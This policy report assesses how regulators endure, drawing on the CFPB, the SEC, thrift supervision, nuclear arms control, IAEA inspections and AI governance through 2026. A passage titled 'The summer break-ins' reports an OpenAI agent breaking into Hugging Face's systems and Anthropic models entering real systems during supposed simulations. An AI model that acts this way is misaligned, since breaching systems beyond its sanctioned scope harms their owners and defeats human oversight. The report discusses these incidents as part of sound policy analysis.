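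In July 2025 Congress used the same budget law that had ended the fuel economy fines to cut the bureau's funding cap from 12% to 6.5%. That November the Justice Department's lawyers adopted a new reading of Dodd-Frank, which directs the Fed to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings". They argued that this meant profits, and the Fed had been losing money since September 2022 because of the interest rates it paid. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected this reading in December as a transparent attempt to starve the bureau. Vought then requested $145 million to cover the bureau's costs through March. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue to Ask Federal Reserve for Funds* (2026) reported that a second judge also rejected the reading in March 2026, in a suit by three community groups. Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt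 CFPB funding* (2026) reported that a third did so in September.

The courts preserved the bureau but could not make it active. Figures from the inspector general and from Gradler (2026), in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, an internal memo, show the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,723 permanent posts in the 2025 budget | 1,174 people in March 2026 |
| Funding cap | 12% of the Fed's adjusted 2009 expenses | 6.5%, or $466.8 million for 2026 |
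| Examinations | 200 completed in 2024 | 64 scheduled for 2026 |
| New investigations | 80 under way when work stopped | 2 opened from February 2025 to January 2026 |
| Complaints received | 534,700 in January 2025 | 897,000 in June 2026 |

Many of the departed staff left voluntarily, which no court can forbid. Gradler's memo proposed keeping only 556 people. Under the 2025 budget, pay alone would have cost $526.4 million, more than the entire new cap. So even a friendly director would have to run a smaller bureau until Congress raised the cap, although the bureau's chief financial officer told the court in July 2026 that it could afford its current staff. The appeals court refused in June to let the cuts proceed immediately, and the case is on hold until early January 2027 at the latest while the Senate considers a permanent director, according to Orrick's *District court grants partial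 stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026).

The bureau's leaders see this as a correction. Gradler argues that the previous director had added about 100 enforcement staff and pursued companies on novel legal theories. Elections are supposed to change priorities, and a new director may legitimately bring fewer cases. But Vought had endorsed abolishing the bureau. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB* (2026) reports that Brian Johnson, the nominee to replace Vought, told senators that abolition was not the intention because the bureau "is a creature of statute".

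The statute's detail also helps explain which work resumed. Dodd-Frank requires the bureau to run a telephone line, a website and a database for complaints, and most of that work resumed in March 2025, after the chief legal officer allowed any work the law required. The Act also lets the bureau examine firms and bring cases, but the inspector general notes that it sets no minimum number of either. Those functions shrank the most. A law that made CAISI permanent would need to require it to test particular kinds of model at particular times, because otherwise a hostile director could keep the centre open and stop testing.

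### Why the SEC outlasted the thrift supervisor

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock and bond markets, has survived since 1934 without the bureau's protected funding. Congress sets its budget every year, and in 2010 lawmakers considered letting it fund itself but decided not to. The SEC seems to have lasted because people depend on it. Companies raise money more cheaply when investors trust their financial statements, and accountants, lawyers and exchanges have built businesses around the SEC's filing rules. Investors can also sue over securities fraud themselves, so some enforcement continues when the SEC pursues fewer cases.

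The SEC has survived, but it has not stayed independent. The law allows no more than three of its five commissioners to come from one party, but it does not require the president to fill the other seats, and the last Democratic commissioner left in January 2026. The commission also lost about 15% of its staff in 2025.

The Office of Thrift Supervision had little of that support when it needed it. Congress created the office in 1989, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, and funded it with fees from the institutions it supervised, which could choose a different regulator. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007, and Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. In May 2008 a senior official at the office let IndyMac, a Californian lender, backdate an $18 million capital injection so that its capital ratio stayed above the threshold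 for a "well capitalised" bank. IndyMac failed two months later, and Washington Mutual failed in September.

Dodd-Frank abolished the office, which closed in 2011. Most of its staff and duties moved to other bank regulators, so savings banks still had supervisors. Congress did not control the annual funding of either the office or the consumer bureau, but the office's income depended on satisfying the largest firms that paid it fees. An AI regulator funded by fees from about five frontier developers would be in a similar position, unless the law set the fees and prevented developers from choosing another regulator.

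## What does nuclear governance show?

Savings banks could choose a lenient supervisor. Governments have even more freedom over nuclear weapons, because they don't have to accept any limit or inspector without agreeing to it. Governments have still tried both strategies. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, signed treaties that set numerical limits on their weapons. Most other countries accepted inspections by a permanent body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Within the United States, a separate agency licenses civilian reactors.

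### One silo, several warheads

In May 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that hold long-range missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the silo limits as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Launchers were a practical proxy for destructive power because satellites could photograph silos but could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

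Engineers had just learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. Such warheads are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The United States first deployed them in 1970 on the Minuteman III, which could carry up to three, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The End of MIRVs for U.S. ICBMs*.

Take a single American silo. With an older one-warhead missile inside, it counted as one launcher and threatened one target. When the Air Force put in a Minuteman III, it still counted as one launcher but threatened three targets. A Soviet silo with an R-36M missile also counted as one, with eight warheads at first and ten in a later version. In general:

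warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

The agreement fixed the first factor and left the second free. Year-by-year estimates by Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, show the result:

| | Launchers | Warheads | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| US land and submarine missiles, end of 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2.4 |
| US land and submarine missiles, end of 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 4.1 |
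| Soviet land-based missiles, end of 1974 | 1,587 | 1,587 | 1.0 |
| Soviet land-based missiles, end of 1979 | 1,398 | 4,186 | 3.0 |

Both sides kept to the launcher freeze. The Soviet Union had increased its land-based launchers from 225 in 1965 to 1,547 in 1972, and that growth stopped after the agreement. The limits constrained the United States less than they seemed to, because they matched the force that the Pentagon had chosen long before, as Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* points out.

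Putting multiple warheads on each missile also made striking first more tempting. An attacker who aims two warheads at each silo must use two single-warhead missiles to destroy one missile. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can threaten five silos with one missile, and if each silo holds a Minuteman III with three warheads, that missile might destroy 15 warheads. By the late 1970s American analysts feared that 210 Soviet missiles carrying 2,100 warheads, two for every American silo, could destroy about 90% of the American land-based missile force.

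The fear was exaggerated. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, used Soviet archives to show that American intelligence had estimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles of that period at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. The Soviet force barely reached the capability Americans had attributed to it in 1991, a decade after those estimates. By then the United States had built new missiles in response. A treaty that let inspectors look inside the missiles would not have settled how accurate they were, but it would have left analysts with less to guess about.

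The US government foresaw that the Soviet Union could develop MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. In 1969 the US arms control agency forecast that by 1978 the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads on its largest missile. That year Gerard Smith, who ran the agency, warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would divert the arms race "into the permitted channels", as Kieninger (2016) recounts in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, left MIRVs out of the 1972 SALT I agreement anyway because they expected the American lead in the technology to last. The Soviet Union deployed its own two years later. An AI developer that expects to stay ahead in training efficiency has a similar reason to welcome a threshold based on compute, so regulators should be wary of its advice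 on where to set one.

### Three treaties and how they ended

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other product of SALT I, limited each side to 200 interceptors, later cut to 100. If neither country can shoot down an incoming attack, each knows the other could retaliate, and neither needs extra missiles to get through a shield. For thirty years neither side built a nationwide defence, although the Soviet Union admitted in 1989 that one of its radars broke the treaty. President George W. Bush's administration considered the treaty outdated, according to the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Window of Vulnerability*, and the United States left in June 2002 after six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles and so closed the gap that SALT had left.

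The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection by 1991. A ban is easier to check than a cap because finding one missile proves a breach, with no need to count the rest. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large force of missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

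New START, in force from February 2011, counted warheads. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 of them on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and own no more than 800 launchers in all. Inspectors could pick a missile and check how many warheads it carried. The treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses*), and the two sides carried out 328 and exchanged over 25,000 notifications (San Antonio Observer). The count was still approximate, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many bombs it could carry.

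The inspections ended well before the limits did. Both governments suspended them in 2020 because of COVID-19, and in February 2023 Russia refused to resume them while the United States was supporting Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia promised to keep to the limits, and the State Department later found no large breach, though it thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

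How much the treaties contributed to smaller arsenals is disputed. The United States deployed more than 10,000 long-range warheads in 1991 and fewer than 2,000 by the mid-2010s. *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (Woolf 2026) describes the cuts as following from better relations. On this account, governments decided they needed fewer weapons, and the treaties mostly recorded those decisions. But the treaties also made it safer for governments to keep to them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States and Russia planned their new missiles and submarines on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits.

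### What replaced the limits

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's central limits, without inspections, for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. A few days later, Russia's position was that it would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The Trump administration wanted a new treaty that included China and also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons.

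By July, according to Russia's envoy in Geneva, the United States had announced no increase in warheads but had said it was ready to draw on its reserve (quoted in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Гатилов*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has little reason to accept a cap. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

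So an informal, conditional restraint has replaced the limits, and only satellites and other intelligence have replaced the inspections. If both countries loaded every missile and bomber fully, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is unlikely, but it estimates that American crews could load bombers within days or weeks. It also notes that the United States has cut funding for the offices that would negotiate and verify a new agreement. A president who wanted a new treaty would have to rebuild that capacity first.

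### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

The first proposal for governing nuclear technology would have created a far stronger institution than any that exists now. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 suggested an international authority that would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material. Any country running such a plant alone would be in breach, so countries would not need to trust inspectors to find cheating. Bernard Baruch presented an American version to the United Nations that June, adding a rule that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

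The American plan failed as much over the order of its steps as over their content. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

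The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker. Its task was to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections became widespread only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers and required every other member to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. The treaty thus relied on an existing institution to check compliance.

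In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan explain part of the difference, and many governments never wanted a bomb. But inspections also made it much harder to build one in secret. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it and decide by consensus, which they failed to reach in 2015 and 2022. Inspections continued because the International Atomic Energy Agency has its own budget, staff and agreements with each country.

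### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. IAEA staff visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and checked the material Iraq had declared. Under the agreements of the time, they had little practical ability to look for anything else. Iraqi scientists in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere were working on enrichment, the process of concentrating the kind of uranium a bomb needs.

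Inspectors didn't discover Iraq's nuclear weapons program until Iraq had lost the 1991 Gulf War and a Security Council resolution let them go almost anywhere. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as one team photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. Before the war, inspectors had correctly reported that all the material Iraq declared was in place, while Iraq was secretly working on a bomb. A compute threshold has the same weakness, because a company's models can all fall below it and still be unsafe.

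The IAEA's response came in two stages:

1. It first used powers it already had. In 1992 its governing board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites. In 1995 the board approved wider use of environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and test for traces of uranium or plutonium.
2. For anything beyond its existing agreements, it needed new legal authority. The board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after the discovery. Countries that accept it must declare far more, including uranium mining and centrifuge manufacturing, and must let inspectors into many more places, often with 24 hours' notice.

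Each country then had to decide whether to accept the protocol. The European Union's members brought it into force in 2004 and the United States in 2009. More than 140 countries have now done so, but Egypt, Syria and Brazil are among those that have not.

The agency's response is fairly good evidence for the institution-first strategy, because its experts learned from the failure, proposed a repair and used their existing mandate while they waited for a new one. But an AI agency could not wait six years for a second treaty or statute, so it would need broad powers of access from the start. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that AI models can complete would double about twenty times in that period.

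### Detection without enforcement in North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. Within months, the IAEA's chemists analysed samples from its plutonium plant and concluded that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, using a power its board had reaffirmed a year earlier. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, which any member may do with three months' notice. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

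A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. When the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration more than thirteen years before its first nuclear test. But no one was both able and willing to act on the finding, since China opposed strong measures in the Security Council and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. Many supporters of better AI testing assume that officials will act once evaluators show that a model is dangerous. The North Korean case is a reason to decide in advance what will happen if a model gets a bad result.

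### The Iran deal and the loss of access

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers combined numerical limits with inspections. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, a level suited to power plants, while weapons generally use about 90%. It could keep at most 300 kilograms of the enriched material and run at most 5,060 centrifuges at its main site. Most limits would end after ten to fifteen years. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol.

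The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. President Trump nevertheless left it in May 2018, arguing that its limits expired too soon and that it ignored Iran's missiles. The Obama administration had made the deal as a political commitment without the Senate's approval, so Trump could end American participation on his own. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and was enriching uranium to 60% by that April.

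In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA has had no access to the most important ones since, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported in October. The war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged more sites. In June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim agreement between the United States and Iran granted inspectors access, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit them (The Express Tribune, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). In September Grossi said inspectors had had virtually no access to any Iranian facility for six months (Israel National News, *IAEA*, 2026). Iran replied that routine inspections were "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, in the words of the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Routine nuclear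 inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026).

The IAEA's latest estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency cannot say how much remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's rule of thumb, about 42 kilograms at that level would be enough for one weapon if enriched further, so the estimated stockpile could supply about ten.

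The IAEA easily passes this report's test of formal survival, since it is nearly seventy years old and still inspects facilities in most of the world. In Iran it no longer passes the test of working survival, though its inspectors did not cause that. The limits they were checking collapsed because the American president changed, and Iran then had less reason to let them in.

### Bodies that outlive their purpose

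Some nuclear institutions have outlasted their usefulness. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 countries in Geneva, has not produced a treaty since it negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in 1996. Diplomats still meet there every year, but it decides by consensus, so any member can block work. The test ban never took effect, because the United States, China and several other countries whose approval is required have not ratified it. But the organisation set up to monitor the ban is still useful. Its worldwide network of sensors picked up all six of North Korea's declared tests.

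The more serious criticism is that a durable regulator can stifle the technology it oversees, and critics usually cite the American nuclear industry as an example. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Opponents said it put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress split it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, while the promotional work went to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department. CAISI faces a similar tension because it tests AI models from inside the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business.

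The NRC then approved very little. No power reactor whose first application went to the NRC operated until 2023, when a new unit at the Vogtle plant in Georgia entered service. The commission has charged applicants roughly $300 an hour in recent years. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its design for approval. It applied at the end of 2016 and got final certification in January 2023.

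Critics blame the commission's incentives. Officials face hearings and headlines after an accident, but nobody holds them responsible for a reactor that a company never built, even if a coal plant pollutes the air in its place. Critics also blame a rule that radiation doses must be "as low as is reasonably achievable". The rule sets no minimum dose, so officials can always ask for a further reduction.

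The record supports only part of this. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because demand for electricity had slowed and interest rates had risen. At Vogtle, the NRC issued the licence in about four years, but construction then took more than ten and cost over twice the original estimate. NuScale's first project was cancelled in November 2023, ten months after certification, because its power had become too expensive. American commercial plants also have an excellent safety record, and no member of the public is known to have died from their radiation. It is hard to say how much of that is due to the NRC, but anyone who weighs the harm from delay should count it.

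Congress and the president have since tried to speed the commission up. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities in both parties, cut fees for advanced reactors and required the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. President Trump went much further in May 2025, issuing executive orders that told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite most of its regulations and reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk. He also directed the Energy Department to approve some test reactors itself. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* a year later makes such dismissals much harder to challenge.

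The NRC's reviews have become faster. In December 2025 it finished its safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, well ahead of the original schedule. It is too early to know whether faster reviews are worse. This history suggests that a slow regulator can be fixed, though the fix took nearly fifty years and came with a loss of independence. Congress could set a deadline for each of an AI body's evaluations from the start. Trump's order pressed the NRC to meet its deadlines but did not make approval automatic when it missed one. That is safer than OpenAI's proposal to let developers release a model whenever CAISI runs late.

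### What does not carry over to AI

Nuclear inspections depend on the difficulty of making bomb material. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, and making either requires large, specialised plants that leave traces. Inspectors can weigh the material and seal it in a container. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy in hours without removing the original, so confirming that the original is still there doesn't show whether anyone else has a copy.

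Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, which is why the proposed AI treaties would track them. Few companies can make them, but those companies sell millions, and the same chip can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. Running a model usually takes far fewer chips than training it, so chip controls do less after a model has leaked.

Warheads were also a natural unit to count once governments agreed to count them, and dangerous AI has no comparable unit. Arms control treaties came closer to limiting what people feared when they moved from counting launchers to counting warheads, but moving from compute to test scores replaces one proxy with another. By the 1980s, nuclear technology was changing slowly enough for a treaty to set limits for ten years or more. The danger was never in serious doubt after Hiroshima, which Woolf sees as the root of the norm against using nuclear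 weapons. AI has had no such event, and governments still disagree about how bad the worst case would be.

AI should be easier to govern than nuclear technology in one respect. Most frontier AI developers are private companies, and the countries where they operate can order them to open their offices, hand over records and stop work. The IAEA needs a sovereign government's consent to enter a building, and it has no police. The United States could give its own inspectors stronger powers over American laboratories than the IAEA has ever had over Iran, without a treaty. But it would need a treaty, or something like one, to know what was happening in Chinese laboratories, and the nuclear record on international inspection is much less encouraging.

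## How have AI rules and AI institutions fared so far?

Congress has not given federal inspectors the right to enter AI laboratories. Since 2023, governments have relied instead on executive orders, voluntary agreements, a few state laws, one large European statute and two small testing institutes. These measures have already faced both political and technical shocks. Opponents of the Biden administration's AI policy took power in January 2025, and in 2026 AI models proved much better at breaking into computer systems than officials had prepared for.

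| Measure | Age in December 2026 | Formal survival | Working survival | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Ended after 15 months | Fail | Fail | Barely tested |
| US institute, now CAISI | 3 years | Pass | Partial | Has no binding rules |
| Executive order 14409 | 6 months | Pass | Seems to pass, though much of it is secret | Partial, since it covers only cyber abilities |
| September accord | 3 months | Pass | First deadlines fall on 31 December | Too vague to judge |
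| California's SB 53 | In force 11 months | Pass | Pass on publishing, unclear on the rest | Partial, since it misses most incidents that hurt nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Pass | Too early | Too early |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 16 months, with fines possible for the last 4 | Pass | Partial, with few staff | Partial, with an ageing threshold |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Pass | Fail for now | Too early |
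| UK institute | 3 years | Pass | Pass | Has no binding rules |

This record is very short, since the oldest measures date from late 2023. At the average termination rate in Lewis's data, 3.8% a year, a new agency has about an 89% chance of lasting three years (0.962^3). Both institutes were likely to survive this long by default, so their survival is weak evidence that either was well designed.

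### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they trained, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have required these reports every quarter.

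The Republican platform that year promised to repeal the order. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the regulation never took effect. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months. It was very vulnerable to a political reversal because it depended entirely on one person's signature.

The order also ended just as companies were starting to build the models it was meant to cover, and the government lost its right to see test results. By outside estimates, the first publicly released model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025.

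The threshold outlived the order. It appears in New York's law as well as California's and, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), in the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act. This fits the earlier finding that duties often outlive the bodies that first carried them out, but here only the number survived. A company that trains a model above the threshold no longer has to tell the federal government anything.

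### The institute that changed its name

The US AI Safety Institute survived the same election. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in November 2023, without a statute. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let its staff test new models before and after release.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks, voluntary agreements with companies and the assessment of foreign models. In the same week, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the administration's allies in the Senate were rewriting a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

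The centre nevertheless kept testing models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI credited the centre's staff with finding two security flaws in an OpenAI agent that could use a computer. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI gave it access to more developers than it had under Biden. By that measure, the institute was working better eighteen months after a hostile change of government than before it.

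The centre's situation was worse by November 2026, when it had no permanent leader and its officials were reporting informally to the White House. Its legal position had not improved either. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a 269-page draft that would have done the same. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it later, and by mid-September neither measure had become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

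### Mythos and the thirty-day review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected companies first so they could fix their products. According to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*, the Trump administration's attitude changed markedly after that announcement. Before then, officials had spent months dismissing AI's security risks and had mostly engaged with the subject by trying to block state safety laws.

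In June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A small group of national security agencies builds a classified test of advanced cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's results pass a classified threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model".
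3. The government asks participating developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to anyone else.
4. The first outsiders to receive the model are "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which can use it to strengthen their defences.

The Federation sees the order's main weakness as the NSA director both setting the standard and judging whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the Federation wants NIST to publish some. It would bring in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. However, an extra assessor would use up part of a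 thirty-day window, and the centres would have to compete for staff who understand the newest models.

The order was a fast response to a capability surprise. It came about two months after the Mythos announcement, while Congress had passed nothing by December. It also sets no compute threshold, so a cheaply trained model with dangerous hacking skills could still qualify. But the order was designed around the hacking threat that prompted it, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. Developers can also legally refuse to take part, and the next president could revoke the order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

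### The summer break-ins

A different kind of surprise followed within weeks, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Anthropic later disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The models were still in their developers' hands, so a review before release would have come too late to prevent these incidents.

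Members of Congress reacted quickly. On 23 July Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The same day Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members, which would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted to add a duty to contain models and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

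There was now an alarming event, strong public interest and a finished text, the combination that the Center for AI Policy had hoped to be ready for. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A day later, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had still enacted nothing, although it had passed a law only eleven weeks after the *Moselle* explosion. The comparison is a little unfair, since the steamboat explosion killed people and the break-ins did not, but it suggests that a ready text and a frightening incident may not be enough when an election is close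 and several bills compete.

### Promises with dates

The White House acted where Congress did not, but again without a binding rule. In September it reached an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic that contained four commitments but no dates. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, is not part of the accord. The administration then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton asking for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

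The companies' pledges gained deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

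An auditor hired in four weeks and paid by the company under review is a modest safeguard. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so two companies could both keep the promise and do very different things. But a public promise has some legal weight. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written by the law firm WilmerHale for its clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that announces an audit and then skips it could face awkward questions from Congress, where Democrats will control both houses from January. The accord is easier to verify than the NSA's classified review, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor.

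### Was the institute used or bypassed?

CAISI had spent more than two years learning to evaluate frontier models when Mythos appeared, so 2026 was the first real test of whether such an institute helps in a crisis. Officials mostly gave the new authority to others. The executive order put the NSA in charge of the standard and the decision, and the September accord relies on private auditors. None of the five officials whom Stan names at the December meeting runs CAISI or the Commerce Department, which houses it.

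It may be slightly too strong to say that CAISI was bypassed. The classified process is closed to outsiders, and CAISI's staff could be contributing to it. The White House was also interested enough to want the centre's officials reporting to it. But people who build a testing body usually hope it will be the one officials turn to, and the visible evidence suggests that CAISI was not.

Officials may have chosen the NSA for practical reasons. Mythos was a cyber threat, and the NSA already had cleared staff, secure facilities and a long history of finding software flaws, none of which CAISI, a small office in NIST, could match. Stix correctly predicted that officials would turn to existing bodies in an emergency, but they chose the strongest one and passed over CAISI, the specialist. No law required them to do otherwise. If Congress had given CAISI a defined role in testing dangerous models,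 the president could still have brought in the NSA, but would have had more trouble leaving CAISI out.

Because the NSA's expertise is in cyber operations, the government's main test of frontier models covers cyber risks but not biological misuse or loss of control, where CAISI's broader experience would have been more useful.

### State laws and five attempts to override them

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its requirement to publish safety plans has worked in the sense that companies have published them. Anthropic posted its compliance framework in December 2025, before the law required it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in July that, after the defeat of SB 1047, three state bills on frontier models had settled on transparency and dropped SB 1047's liability for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly finds an emerging consensus on published safety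 frameworks, despite federal opposition to state laws. This consensus is easy to keep because most large developers already had frameworks.

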